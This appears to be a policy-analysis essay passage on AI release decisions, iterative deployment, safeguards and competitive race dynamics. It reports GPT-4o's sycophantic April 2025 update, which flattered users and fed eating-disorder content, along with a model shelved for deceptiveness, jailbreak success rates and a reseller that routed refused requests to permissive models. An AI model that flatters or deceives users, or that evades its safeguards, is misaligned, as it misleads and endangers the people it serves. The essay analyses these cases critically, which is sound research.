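Anthropic was under less obligation to pause in November than it would have been a year earlier, because in February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

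OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as the change does not raise the overall level of risk. Such exceptions have the same weakness as marginal risk comparisons, because one developer's careless release can give others a reason to lower their standards.

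The November pause shows that Anthropic can still hold models back without the old pledge, but Anthropic had a lead when it paused. Jagran Josh reports that in mid-November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a widely used index of model ability, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Neon at 61. The pause is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic would do if holding a model back would let a rival overtake it, which is when a pledge matters most.

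Some evidence suggests that Anthropic accepts real losses. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June. That estimate is his own, and the decision to hold Mythos back was already under way when the policy changed.

### Amodei, Mowshowitz and the "race to the top"

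Critics have long argued that a safety-minded company at the front of the field makes everyone else hurry. Amodei answers that Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. As an example, he says that when candidates join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in it.

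He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He still rejects a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can make the technology safe. According to Business Today, he also thinks voluntary commitments are not enough and wants regulators to be able to stop the training or deployment of models that fail safety requirements.

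Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic pushes its rivals to compete on both safety and capability. They copy some of its safety practices, but they also try harder to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he finds even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He adds that Amodei himself admits a company can set an example from second place. Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic comes to believe it can't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would know when that was the case.

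Their disagreement depends partly on how much rivals copy each other. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

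Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get only the access each assessment needs. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has not fully kept its own promise either. Anthropic's example therefore seems to have moved OpenAI partway toward fulfilling Altman's pledge.

Competition also makes it hard for a company to know whether its restraint achieves anything. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI and Google had launched new models less than two weeks earlier, so any response to Anthropic's release pause will show only in their next launches.

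## Iterative deployment: the argument that early release improves safety

OpenAI has argued for years that developers learn to make AI safe partly by releasing it, and calls its policy iterative deployment. If OpenAI is right, withholding a model has a downside for safety, and a safeguard that allows more people to use a product also helps developers learn. What they learn could prevent more harm later than the wider use causes now.

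### How the argument runs

OpenAI first tried gradual release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that releasing smaller versions first gave the company time to study the risks before deciding whether to release larger ones. After nearly two years of selling access to GPT-3, OpenAI staff wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that deployment had taught them far more than research alone could have.

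OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) extends the argument to society. The company wanted to avoid having only one chance to get a very powerful system right, and thought a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (early 2025) bases the policy on the view that the first AGI is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

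Together these texts make an argument in five steps:

1. Developers cannot foresee every failure or misuse. In a comment to a US agency, OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab".
2. Real use reveals some of these problems while systems are still weak and mistakes are cheap.
3. The developer uses what it learns to protect the next system, which is similar enough for the lessons to apply.
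4. Meanwhile, society adapts to several small changes more easily than to one large one.
5. A technique that lets a developer release one system safely therefore also lowers the risk from later ones.

A simple inequality shows when early release reduces total harm:

h + a < k × H

Here h is the harm the release does now, H is the harm expected from later systems if nobody learns the lessons, k is the share of H that the lessons prevent, and a is any harm the release adds by speeding up those later systems. Nobody has measured k or a, but with invented figures of h = 2, H = 100 and k = 5%, the release causes 2 units of harm and prevents 5. If it also adds 4 units by speeding up development, it causes 6 units in total and does more harm than good.

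The argument therefore needs four conditions:

- Somebody notices the failures.
- The damage is recoverable.
- Fixes arrive before the next, stronger system.
- The release does not shorten the time available for safety work.

### GPT-2's nine months

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, as Synced reported in *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

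By then, researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found text from each version. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, the average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more comfortable releasing the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but it had said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in practice.

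Most of this did not require a public release. OpenAI gave research partners access to versions it had not published, and it developed the detector itself. Publication mainly showed how people would use the smaller models. OpenAI watched online forums and found some people discussing misuse, but they had little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that these people were a less immediate threat than OpenAI had thought. They conceded that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe.

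The delay also gained less time than it might seem, because by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the exercise was also meant to set a precedent for handling riskier research. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

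GPT-2's release met the condition that any damage be recoverable, but only because the model was weak. OpenAI published the weights at each stage and could not have taken them back if serious misuse had followed.

### What customers did with GPT-3

From June 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through a programming interface. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the company could detect misuse and cut off the users responsible. OpenAI had prepared mainly for people using GPT-3 for political disinformation and Codex, its programming model, for malware. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

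OpenAI described these misuses as either unforeseen or more common than expected, without saying which were which. It had already listed spam as a danger in February 2019, so the medical advertising was probably more common than expected. Knowing how common a misuse is still helps a company with limited staff decide what to look for first.

OpenAI initially limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier disinformation campaigns had relied on long articles. When it tried longer answers with a small number of customers, it found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking. It came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were the greater risk.

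Some lessons carried over to later models, as the argument for early release requires. OpenAI had filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it thought of the model as a research project. Its work on misuse produced classifiers for hate, violence and other banned content, which it used to clean the data for later models. OpenAI had also just ended the waiting list for the interface, citing greater confidence in its ability to catch misuse. It published no misuse rates, so outsiders cannot tell whether harm per user had fallen.

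### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

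User ratings were part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which can favour agreeable answers. Suppose OpenAI's main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. The combined reward then depends on how much weight the ratings get:

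| Weight on user ratings (invented figures) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the second case, training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted the signals, but it believed that the ratings and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

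Before release, automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured it, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

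Users soon complained. OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was finished roughly five days after the update's rollout began.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let faults such as deception, unreliability or poor personality block a launch even when quantitative results are good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even minor changes. This is the company's own account of its process. Its decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for deceptiveness, is at least consistent with the promise to block launches over such faults.

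The episode is good evidence that real use can expose a fault that formal tests miss, and that a company can act on it within days. But this fault was unusually easy to notice and fix, because users could see the flattery and OpenAI had an older version ready. Someone who secretly gets help with a weapon, by contrast, will not complain about the answer. OpenAI could also have learned much of the lesson without the release, by listening to its testers.

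Feedback from real use had also helped create the fault. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns of a related danger when developers train new models on material selected through people's use of earlier ones. This selection acts as a hidden reward that nobody designed, and it may conflict with safety training.

### Objections and replies

Some harms cannot be undone. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, says that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them. OpenAI largely accepts this for the most dangerous systems. OpenAI said in its 2025 statement that it may test such systems in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users, or release their outputs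 instead of the systems themselves. The argument for iterative deployment therefore applies only to systems whose worst failures are bearable, and developers have to know which systems those are before release.

Lessons from one release may also not apply to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that the method works best when releases are very frequent and differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always be so similar. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that AI has already changed abruptly several times and will do so again. The 2025 statement itself calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive. Developers also now have less time to apply these lessons. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, but in 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of GPT-6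 Astra.

Release can also start a race, as critics say ChatGPT did. OpenAI answered in the 2023 essay, reposted as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, that many at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon but develop slowly from there. If AGI came later, computing hardware could pile up in the meantime, and a developer could then use it all at once for a sudden jump in ability. This argument works only if the hardware would pile up anyway. A successful product attracts money for more chips, so early release may create some of the surplus it is supposed to use up. The same essay lists an unsafe race among the reasons OpenAI would change its policy, and OpenAI's 2026 *Built for broad benefit* supports coordinated action to slow frontier development when safety needs time to catch up.

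The public never agreed to take part in iterative deployment. Chaudhry called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and that people without a conflict of interest should help decide. OpenAI's best reply is that gradual release lets people work out what they want while the stakes are fairly low. That is a reason to release weak systems early, but it doesn't mean the public has consented, especially people who never use the product but receive spam made with it.

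Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and later led policy research at OpenAI, supports iterative deployment but objected to how the company defended it in a 2025 statement. The statement described GPT-2's release as disproportionately cautious. Brundage answered that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, exactly as the later policy recommends. He feared that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof to people urging caution, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, whereas Saunders would put that burden on the company.

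Limited trials could provide much of the knowledge at lower risk. They have one real weakness, which is that they miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of showing it:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

A fault that occurs about once in 100,000 conversations has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300,000. Another 100 million conversations would bring about 1,000 more cases but teach the developer little more about the fault. Harm keeps growing with use after learning levels off, which favours expanding in stages, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 2, over going straight to a mass release.

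Developers also learn only from the people included in a trial. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes that a neutral board choose early users, so that users need not fear losing access for reporting something embarrassing. Early access can also help defenders directly. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models an AI developer that decides when attackers and defenders get each new system. If both get it at once, defenders must keep improving just to maintain their position, but if defenders get it first, they gain a protective lead. The model relies on AI-generated estimates of capability, but its result fits the reasoning behind Project Glasswing.

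Another alternative is to require evidence of safety before release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes a growing focus on showing that a system is safe enough before deployment, for instance through safety cases. A safety case can only cover dangers that someone has thought of, so it would work best alongside a limited trial.

### Karnofsky: release the rules early

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, makes a related argument about safety rules in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024). He notes that other industries took decades to develop mature risk management, and argues that AI companies should instead adopt rough rules now, see where they fail and revise them, much as they do with products.

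His main example is the if-then commitment, a rule that ties a dangerous ability to the protections it requires. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes these commitments, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies contain them.

Karnofsky wants companies to experiment with the rules that restrain them, whereas OpenAI's argument is about experimenting with the systems themselves. Publishing a draft rule gives attackers nothing, and the company can replace it the next day. An early rule can still do harm if it reassures people without protecting them. Karnofsky's argument also doesn't depend on releasing products early, since a company could adopt strict rules and sell nothing. He accepts that governments can't revise laws so easily, and suggests that they require broad features such as outside audits and leave the details to companies. He discloses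 that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He later joined Anthropic and, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, said companies can try out policies that regulators could later impose.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks. When a company materially changed an existing commitment, it weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document in 75% of cases. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to just under half. Loosening a rule can also be a sensible correction, which Karnofsky's approach allows for.

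The secrecy is harder to defend. For 64% of material changes, companies did not explain in their account of the revision which commitment had changed and how, and for 30% they did not even mention the general type of commitment. They were more open about strengthening commitments than about weakening them. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had also removed a numerical example, a doubling in speed, from its threshold for AI that accelerates research. Zhu relied on AI models for much of the classification, and no other person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Karnofsky had asked critics to judge companies by visible progress from one version to the next. Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Neither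 California nor the European Union requires this yet.

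## How much of the safety gain wider release used up

Developers may learn from an early release, but it causes harm in the meantime. How much harm it adds depends on how much the safeguard changed harm per use, how much use grew, and what the developer would have done without the safeguard. In the table below, "measured" means someone outside the company counted or tested something, and "claimed" means the reason or figure comes from the developer. "Unknown" means the evidence is missing, and in the counterfactual column it marks a judgement.

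| Safeguard | Barrier removed | Likeliest counterfactual | Harm per use | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF on ChatGPT | Too little usefulness (claimed) | A somewhat worse chatbot, or a later one (unknown) | Fewer falsehoods and harmful answers (claimed) | About 100 million monthly users in two months (measured) |
| Filters on DALL·E 2 | Embarrassment (claimed) | A later or smaller release (unknown) | Lower, with no rate published (claimed) | About 28 times as many images a day (claimed) |
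| Refusal training for GPT-4's image input | Privacy law (claimed) | Release with blurred faces (unknown) | Over 98% of requests to identify people refused (claimed) | From a pilot to all paying users (number unknown) |
| Azure's content filter | Buyers' fear of embarrassment (claimed) | Most sales anyway, fewer public chatbots (unknown) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's own threshold (claimed) | A delay of months, or weaker protection (unknown) | Successful jailbreaks down from 86% to 4.4% in tests before launch (claimed) | Unknown |
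| Classifiers on Claude Fable 5 | Hacking ability too dangerous to sell (claimed) | Release weeks or months later (claimed) | 5% of simple attack tasks completed, against 57% on Opus 4.8 (claimed) | From selected partners to everyone (number unknown) |

The only outside measurement in the table is an estimate of ChatGPT's audience. Outsiders have attacked several of the safeguards, but nobody has measured how much any of them changed harm across real use. The offsetting formula can therefore give only ranges.

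### DALL·E 2

OpenAI published no violation rate for DALL·E 2 after the preview, so any change in harm per image has to be guessed. Better filters might have cut it to a fifth of the preview's level, but opening the system to strangers might have raised it fivefold, since hostile users roughly quadrupled BlenderBot 3's failure rate. Use grew 28-fold, so these guesses imply between 5.6 and 140 times as much total harm as the preview caused.

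That comparison assumes people who misused DALL·E 2 had no other tool. The next table relaxes that assumption. Its second row varies the share of added misuse that would have happened on Stable Diffusion anyway, while keeping harm per image constant.

| What OpenAI would otherwise have done | Range for the unknowns | Total harm with the filtered release | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the preview, with no rival tool | Harm per image 0.2 to 5 times the preview's | 5.6 to 140 times as much | Harm per image falls by 96% |
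| Kept the preview, with Stable Diffusion available | 10% to 90% of the added misuse would have happened there | 1.1 to 7.6 times as much | 100% would have happened there |
| Opened it to everyone without filters | Filters stop 50% to 95% of harmful images, and 10% to 90% of blocked users succeed elsewhere | 5% to 86% less | Filters stop nothing, or everyone blocked succeeds elsewhere |

For example, if 90% of the added misuse would have happened anyway, the ratio in the second row is 28/(1 + 27 × 0.9), or about 1.1.

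The second row fits the history best, because Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, while OpenAI was still sending invitations. But OpenAI is unlikely to have kept a small preview for years while competitors took the market, so the filters probably added harm only for as long as wider release would otherwise have been delayed. If OpenAI would have launched without filters, the third row applies, and there the filters reduce harm under every assumption except the two extremes.

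### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's millions of innocent requests hardly affect its cyber risk, which comes from a small number of attackers. They could already use Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests suggest would give them a working Firefox exploit in about 5.0% of attempts. While Fable 5's classifiers hold, it gives them nothing better. If a universal jailbreak defeats the classifiers, their chance rises to 88.4%. For a jailbreak that works on d days of the year, the average chance is:

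5.0% + (d/365) × (88.4% − 5.0%)

A jailbreak that worked for one week would raise the average to 6.6%. One that worked for 22 days would double it, and one that worked for 90 days would raise it to about 26%.

| What Anthropic would otherwise have done | Harm over the year, if a jailbreak works for 0 to 90 days | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the model restricted all year | The same to 5.1 times as much | 0 days |
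| Sold it three months later with the same protection | The same to 1.25 times as much | 0 days |
| Sold it at once without classifiers | 49% to 90% less | 199 days |
| Watched a rival sell an equally capable, unguarded model | Little change | None |

The second row assumes that the days when the jailbreak works are spread evenly over the year, so delaying the sale by three months would avoid a quarter of them. The third assumes that Fable 5's own refusals would work about as well as Opus 4.8's. All four rows assume a constant number of attackers. If easier hacking attracted twice as many, harm would double again.

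The table leaves out the benefit of public sale to people who repair software. If a jailbreak worked for one week, defenders would need to use Fable 5 to prevent about 24% of the harm to return total harm to its earlier level. If it worked for 90 days, they would need to prevent about 80%.

Anthropic says the alternative was a delay of weeks or months, which makes the second row the most plausible for the summer of 2026. If so, the earlier sale raised the year's harm by between zero and about a quarter. By late November the fourth row had become more relevant, because OpenAI was selling two models that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, although with its own filters.

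### What counts of harm can show

Better data on total harm would narrow these ranges, but published figures mostly count what companies caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that these mostly "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster".

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware. The researchers scored each account on the threat the user posed, how much the model had contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

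The rise could mean that attackers were getting more from Claude, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not represent all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone the attackers it missed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one of the serious cases, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic believes lone operators can now run campaigns that needed many skilled people a year earlier.

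Only one case of misuse that Anthropic found involved Fable or Mythos models, and it was distillation. That is encouraging for the classifiers, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months by the end of August. Anthropic also selected its most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical.

Counting cases equally can mislead as well. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that wrote political comments and made cartoons. Most of the posts got little or no response. A tally that weighted each of these operations the same as the theft from 200 organisations would be a poor measure of harm.

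Counts of AI-made abuse imagery have similar problems. The Center for Countering Digital Hate could estimate Grok's output of sexualised images of children because Grok posted the pictures publicly, but nobody can sample what people make with downloaded models. Public incident databases depend heavily on press reports, so they miss most private misuse and grow when journalists pay more attention.

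Suppose a company finds 100 cases of misuse one year and 200 the next. If it caught 10% of all cases in the first year and 20% in the second, there were 1,000 cases in both years. If use tripled over the same period, misuse per use fell by two thirds. If use would also have tripled without the safeguard, the safeguard may have prevented 2,000 cases in the second year, even though the published count doubled.

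Even a correct count of blocked requests doesn't show how much harm a developer prevented. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a reseller that gave virologists access to Claude from a country where Anthropic offers no service. Whenever Claude refused a request, the reseller's software sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic could not say whether the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm.

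### Seat belts and careless driving

Economists have better data on offsetting in road safety, where officials count deaths. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that in the mid to late 1960s, the US government required cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and other safety features. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman used earlier trends and economic conditions to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He compared this with the actual number and found no benefit. In Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he explains that the rules led to more accidents but made each one less harmful, so driver deaths stayed about the same.

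Peltzman theorized that people drive more aggressively when they feel better protected, which also endangers pedestrians and cyclists. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* counters that data he had not considered show that the safety standards worked. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some of this offsetting behaviour, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out that most tests had found offsetting behaviour but relied on aggregate data, which makes it hard to isolate how drivers behave.

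Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), used a better method to isolate the effect of belt use on deaths. US states adopted seat belt laws at different times from December 1984 onwards, and their data covered belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997. People are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, which makes belts look harmful in a simple comparison of belt use and deaths, so Cohen and Einav looked at the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

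Cohen and Einav then separated deaths of people in cars from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts encourage careless driving, pedestrian deaths should rise. They found no significant effect on deaths outside cars and a clear fall in deaths inside them. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government had predicted.

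*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* replicated their main estimates and extended the data to 2019. Over the longer period, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, a record of replications.

People with safer equipment evidently don't always take enough extra risk to cancel the whole safety gain, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from AI developers. A driver who speeds because of a seat belt still risks injury, a fine and a wrecked car, while most of the harm from AI misuse falls on strangers rather than the developer.

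Use can also grow much more with AI than with seat belts. Laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents, so drivers would need to have 1.7 to 2 times as many serious accidents to cancel that gain, which would take a drastic change in behaviour. A software company can multiply its users by 20 in a few weeks, enough to cancel even a 95% cut in harm per use. A safeguard may also determine whether a model goes on sale at all, whereas a seat belt changes how someone drives a car that is already on the road.

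### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Competition can use up more of the safety gain, because one developer's release puts pressure on the others. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models this as a race between two states to deploy a risky technology. With some changes to the model, the players could also represent companies.

Each player has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise by chance over time. In every round, a player can wait, deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker and safer one if it has the knowledge. The more capable version has a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster. At level 3, a player has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. Both players lose 1 point if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the player who loses the race loses e points, where e is between 0 and 1.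 This value, called enmity, measures how badly a player wants to avoid losing.

In one example, e is 0.3, and one player starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. If the most capable version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both players can do best by waiting. They deploy only if the player who is behind catches up, and then they use the safer version, which has a 5% risk. If the most capable version's risk is below about 17%, both players always deploy the most capable version they can.

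Now suppose that safety research cuts the risk of the capable version from 21% to 16%. Before the improvement, the laggard catches up in about 43% of races, and a tied race has about an 8.7% chance of ending in disaster:

0.43 × 0.087 ≈ 0.037

After the improvement, the leader deploys the capable version at once. Although each deployment of that version is about a quarter safer than before, the overall risk from the race rises more than fourfold, to about 17%.

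Safety work can tempt players into deploying a riskier version only if they are not already deploying the riskiest one. Once they are, further safety work lowers the total risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a small safety improvement until they can make a large one. The stronger the enmity between players, the sooner safety work starts to help, because desperate rivals will deploy dangerous technology anyway.

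In June 2026, no company was selling the public a model with Mythos's hacking ability, so Anthropic's classifiers could increase the total risk by making wider release possible, as in the theoretical model. By late November, several very capable models were on sale, so better classifiers were more likely to reduce the total risk. The same change happened with image generators when Stable Diffusion appeared.

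The model assumes that players suffer from every disaster they cause, but a company may lose little when a customer uses its AI system to rob someone else. Such a company has less reason to delay release even without a safeguard. The initial danger is therefore greater, but adding a safeguard is also less likely to be what prompts the company to release.

### Money for the next model

The race model also assumes players progress at a fixed rate, so selling a product can't speed up research. In practice, sales pay for computing and staff. When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, an unaudited figure projected from recent sales.

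Only the revenue that a safeguard adds should count against it. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, so if a customer would otherwise have sent the same work to Opus, half of the payment is extra. If the company would have sold Fable 5 three months later anyway, the extra income lasts only three months. With invented sales of $20 billion a year, this gives:

$20 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 = $2.5 billion

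A one-off sum of that size would bring advanced AI forward by less than two days, according to the conversion Christiano used for ChatGPT in 2023. Habryka's much higher estimates imply a larger speedup, and neither man had good data. The calculation also leaves out investors, who may pay for several years of expected growth after one successful launch, and rivals, who may spend more to catch up.

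RLHF probably has a larger indirect effect than later safeguards, because it helped create the market that they only extended. But supervised tuning could have supported much of the same business, so most of the industry's revenue would have come without RLHF, though somewhat later.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He also argues that one or two extra years would be far more useful now than in 2023, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from them how alignment fails. If he is right, each week of acceleration now sets safety back more than it did in 2023.

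Amodei attributes the recent speed-up mainly to AI systems that help build their successors. A developer can use a model this way without selling it, and misuse classifiers for the public don't prevent this. Withholding a product would still cut the income that pays for computing, but a company with enough money could keep accelerating in private.
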